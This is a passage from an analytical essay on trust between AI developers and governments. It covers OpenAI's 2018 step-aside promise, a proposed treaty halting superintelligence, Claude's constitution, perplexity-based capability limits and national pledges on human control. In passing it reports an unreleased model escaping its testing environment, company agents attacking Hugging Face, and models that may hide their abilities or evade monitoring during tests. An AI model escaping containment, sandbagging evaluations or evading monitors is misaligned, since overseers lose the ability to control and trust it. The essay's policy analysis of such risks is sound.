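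Sutskever and Brockman had described facing Patell and Guest's power shift problem themselves. Musk may have sincerely meant to give up control, but they could not be sure that he would still want to when control was worth more, and by then they would have had less power to make him. They argued that it made no sense to let Musk become a dictator if he chose, because OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which all of them feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create. In the same email they questioned Altman's motives for wanting to be chief executive.

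Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. Several researchers left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction and founded Anthropic in 2021. Sutskever voted to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 and started Safe Superintelligence the following year. OpenAI was founded partly to keep one laboratory from controlling AI, and its former leaders and staff have since started at least three competitors. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each extra team usually makes the race more dangerous.

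This distrust is difficult to separate from the desire for money. In a 2015 email, Altman proposed that the technology belong to the world through a non-profit, while the people working on it would receive start-up-like pay if it succeeded. Founders also have good reason to tell recruits and donors that a competitor is dangerous, whether or not they believe it. And the two sides in a lawsuit selected these emails to help their own cases.

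Distrust seems to explain the founding of OpenAI better than its later growth. In 2015 it had no product, and a non-profit was an odd choice for people who mainly wanted to get rich. But advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and most investors who fund it expect a return. Google, Meta and Amazon would have had commercial reasons to develop AI even if all their executives had trusted one another. Perfect assurance might have persuaded some of OpenAI's founders to work together for longer, but there would still have been more than one laboratory.

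The same is probably true of states. A government that trusted a foreign enforcer completely might still want its own AI industry for jobs, taxes and prestige. The builder could allow this if the rules limited only AI systems strong enough to threaten the enforcer. But a rival would then have to believe that the builder was not using the limit to hold back foreign companies.

### An agreement that nobody build one yet

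If no builder can reassure its rivals in time, they could all agree to wait. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their main concern is that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, but a halt would also stop any one party from building an unbeatable enforcer.

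The United States and China would lead the coalition. The treaty would ban any training that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, a limit that several leading models had already passed when the draft appeared. Training that used between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building.

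This limit leaves little room for cheating, because sixteen H100s would need roughly two to five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, depending on how efficiently they ran. But a hidden stock of 1,000 could do it in a month or less. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They would therefore let each country do its own checking as well, and have inspectors and intelligence agencies look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers.

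Better algorithms would weaken the limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what once took almost 3,900. They therefore propose also banning some AI research and checking compliance by interviewing the people able to do it, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would find this ban harder to check than a limit on chips, because a researcher can have a good idea without any equipment.

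Even so, a rival could check a halt more easily than it could check a finished enforcer. It would have to know whether anyone was training a powerful AI, but not whether an enforcer had fair rules or a hidden loyalty. A halt would also let every state keep its army, so a mistake would not immediately leave anyone defenceless.

The states would still need good evidence of one another's restraint. If they fear superintelligence enough, they are in an assurance game, and inspections could give them the confidence to hold back. If a government thinks the danger is small and the prize is enormous, it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will look for ways to cheat. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

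Countries other than the United States and China would have their own reasons for distrust. Those two would be the first members of the governing council and could add others later. They would pressure countries that refused to join, first with sanctions and possibly later by disrupting their AI projects. A smaller country would have to trust that the two powers were not secretly exempting themselves. With only two members on the council, if one cheated, the other could not outvote it.

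A halt would also have to begin before AI systems became too capable. Scher and colleagues warn that once an AI can do much of AI research, inspectors must control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. That point may be close, since AI agents already write most of the code at some leading companies.

Ending the halt could be as dangerous as starting it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems and there is a single, globally monitored project to develop AI. If states doubted that the project would ever begin, or that it would treat them fairly, each would want to be ready to race when the restrictions ended. A state might train engineers, build power stations and draw up plans for chip factories. None of this would break the treaty, but other states would struggle to tell it from preparations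 to cheat.

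## What AI companies and governments have promised their rivals so far

Several companies and governments have made public promises about how they will use powerful AI and when they would hold back, but none has offered the world a rule-enforcing AI. The table lists the main promises, some of which are still proposals.

| Promise | Made to | Who could spot a breach | Cost of breaking it | Who can revoke it |
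|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI, and help it (2018) | Humanity | Hardly anyone, since OpenAI decides which projects qualify | Bad publicity | OpenAI |
| OpenAI will follow certain safety commitments (2025) | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The attorneys general | Possible legal action | OpenAI, probably only with their consent |
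| Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, Anthropic included (2026) | Users and the public | Anyone, but only for released models | Bad publicity and unhappy staff | Anthropic |
| AI companies would limit how far AI exceeds human ability (proposed 2026) | One another | Nobody has the job yet | Not settled | Not settled |
| The United States and China will keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Each other | Spies, at best | Diplomatic embarrassment | Either government |
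| Governments would keep humans in control of AI (proposed 2026) | Other G20 members | Independent checkers, if governments agree to them | Not settled | Not settled |

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's founders set it up partly to keep Google from controlling AGI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

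A company that kept this promise would leave one fewer competitor in the race just when it was becoming most dangerous. But OpenAI alone judges whether another project shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to success. It could keep competing with Anthropic, for instance, by deciding that Anthropic was still three years from success.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause and a limit on investors' earnings as parts of a structure that gave the company good incentives. OpenAI gave up the limit when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026, its chief executive set out five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. He did not repeat the promise to step aside, and Euronews (2026) reported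 the next day that OpenAI had dropped it. The charter was still on the company's website in June, so the promise may formally stand, but a competitor would be unwise to rely on it.

OpenAI had little to give up when it made the promise in 2018. By 2026, keeping it could have meant handing over one of the most valuable businesses in the world. Altman acknowledges that OpenAI has become "a much larger force in the world" and promises to be open about when and why its principles change. That would warn rivals of a change, but the warning would be useful only if it came while they could still act on it.

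There is also a decent argument for dropping the clause. If every company helped the leader, the race would slow down, but the leader would have no strong competitor left. Altman has compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and wants "no one to have the ring". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also opposes concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals. This might reassure a rival, but a rule-enforcing AI would concentrate power in just this way, and OpenAI has not said what it would do if it were about to build one.

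OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed its restructuring, have more force. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, the commitments cover decisions such as how to test and supervise an unreleased model. The group wants OpenAI's non-profit parent to answer for how the company handled its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The attorneys general can investigate and sue if OpenAI breaks its promises. But they are American officials who protect the public in their own states, so the Chinese government could hardly expect them to act on its behalf if an OpenAI model favoured the United States.

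### A model that should refuse its maker

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution, and says its more specific guidelines should never conflict with the constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes a passage telling Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The passage compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Elsewhere the constitution describes a seizure of power by Anthropic or its employees as among the worst things that could happen.

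Outsiders can partly test this promise. A foreign government could open an ordinary account, ask Claude in many different ways to help a company take over a country, and count the refusals. This would show how the released model behaves when someone asks openly, but it would not cover models that Anthropic keeps to itself. When Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, it said that some of its specialised models did not fully fit the constitution.

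The refusals may matter more inside the company. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, so an employee who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model would have to do much of the work without Claude or trick it into helping. Either would take time and give colleagues more chance to notice. The refusals would hinder Anthropic's leaders less, because they have the weights and could train a version that did not refuse.

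A rival might also disagree with Claude about what is legitimate. Under the constitution, Claude considers whether someone is gaining power openly and through a fair process, and whether that power remains subject to real checks. If an elected American government ordered Anthropic to build an enforcer, Claude might see a lawful order from a democracy, while China would see a foreign state taking control of the world. Even if every state had agreed to the enforcer, it would be hard to say that it was subject to real checks if nobody could overrule it.

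Anthropic can change the constitution whenever it likes. Lawfare objects that the document borrows the authority of public law, though it is still a corporate product and Anthropic has the last word. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft on some of the hardest questions people have ever faced. Both points seem right. A company that has only begun to learn what its AI should do needs to be able to correct mistakes, but a rival can't put much trust in a rule that its author may rewrite next month. Anthropic could reassure rivals a little by promising six months' public notice before weakening the passages on power.

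### An argument about how to measure a limit

Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that AI companies would agree on a series of limits, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before it passed each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment.

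As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or how violations would be punished. They also want the same rules to apply to every company, so that careful ones are not left behind. An offer to hold back if everyone else does commits a company to nothing until the others accept. A company that meant to race could make the same offer and blame its competitors for refusing, so the competitors would learn more about that company by accepting.

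OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave one word a probability of 0.5 and the next a probability of 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid companies to go below a certain score.

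Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but found three drawbacks. One is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model is trained on tasks such as solving problems and writing code, which can make it far more capable with almost no change in perplexity.

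*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for several OpenAI models on two measures: *loss*, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and Anthropic's version of an index of general ability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.88, but scored only 137. A limit between these two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

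Companies could also cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan thinks a company could easily make its perplexity figure look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. The model would give any word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and no limit would apply to it.

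Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could try something less obvious, such as altering a model so that every correct word got nine-tenths of its former probability. This would raise a perplexity of 10 to about 11, and the company could undo the change after the test. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think the limit would depend on the companies' good faith unless skilled auditors could read the training methods and data. They add that it may be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company might have honest reasons to change how it trains.

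Kaplan still worries that companies would respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The limit might still slow progress. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that openly available models with the same perplexity have improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best openly available models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, progress that now takes a year would take almost two under a limit.

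Kaplan wants companies to track three measures instead of a single number: how capable a model is once trained, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. These measures are closer to what rivals care about but harder to check, partly because a model may hide its abilities during a test.

### Restraint that costs something

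In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its testing environment. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. He called this very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese competitors. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed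 out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving its models to making them safe.

These steps are good evidence that the companies can stop when they are worried, which some people had doubted. They are weaker evidence about what the companies would do with a decisive advantage. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights, both of which an aggressive builder would also want. Outsiders would struggle to check the delay, and Anthropic's researchers could keep looking for better training methods during it.

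Rivals could learn more from another of Amodei's proposals, under which companies would wait a set number of days after training their most advanced new models before using them for AI research. This would hinder an aggressive builder, since using AI to improve AI is probably its quickest route to a decisive advantage. Accepting this delay would resemble Gorbachev's withdrawal of the tanks he would have needed for an invasion. Only people inside the company could tell whether it was keeping such a promise. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants the law to require outside evaluators with access like that of employees.

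Publishing figures also carries a risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company hesitated because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing this can make a close race more dangerous. The risk is smaller here because OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different texts and in different units, so their figures show how fast each is improving but not which is ahead. A shared limit would need a shared test, which Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create, but the test would also show everyone who was ahead.

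### What governments have pledged

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems, but the pledge is believable because few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. For the same reason, it probably changed little in either government's plans.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It could give poorer countries a voice and a share of the benefits of AI. But the proposal put no limit on what China could build, and other powers may distrust an organisation that one of the main competitors designed and would host.

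Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to reach an agreement in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says countries must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) says the "Manchester Compact" would require that people be able to intervene in what AI systems do, and would include incident reports and independent safety checks.

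The principle of human control leaves open which humans must be in control. A builder could keep a secret override for its enforcer, which is what its rivals fear, and still truthfully tell the G20 that a human was in charge. If the compact instead meant that no AI may ever overrule governments, it would forbid a rule-enforcing AI. Rivals might prefer such a ban because it would be easier to check.

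A government could also sincerely promise to keep its AI under control and still fail. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

Britain has so far risked little. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces an AI law. Passing a law first would have been a stronger signal, since it would have burdened British companies whatever other countries did. But most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so a British law would have reassured those companies' rivals only slightly.

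### Whether modest promises help

Most of these promises are still not binding, but they can be useful because a written promise makes a change of mind easier to notice. OpenAI had published its promise to step aside, so journalists could report its absence from the company's new principles. Employees can also hold their managers to a published promise, and negotiators can use it as a starting point.

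A small step can also lead to others. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures within two weeks of OpenAI's and said he was responding in kind. Larsen and colleagues similarly support a limit on perplexity because they think people would notice the worst cheating and could improve the rule over time. They accept that companies could cheat and that the limit would miss much of what makes models capable. They want a reasonable outside body to judge disputes, which Pachocki's proposal doesn't provide.

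A modest promise could give more time to a builder that means to break it. Larsen and colleagues warn that under a limit, companies would keep discovering better methods that they were not allowed to use. Someone could leak or steal these methods, and a company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once and quickly make up most of the lost progress. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit research on the methods as well, but that limit is much harder to check.

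Ivanov's estimate suggests that if honest companies moved at 52 per cent of their normal speed while one company secretly carried on at full speed, the cheat would gain almost six months on them in a year. The leading American companies are usually closer together than that, so a company that started slightly behind could finish well ahead. If auditors checked every three months and always caught cheating, a cheat could gain at most about six weeks before they found out.
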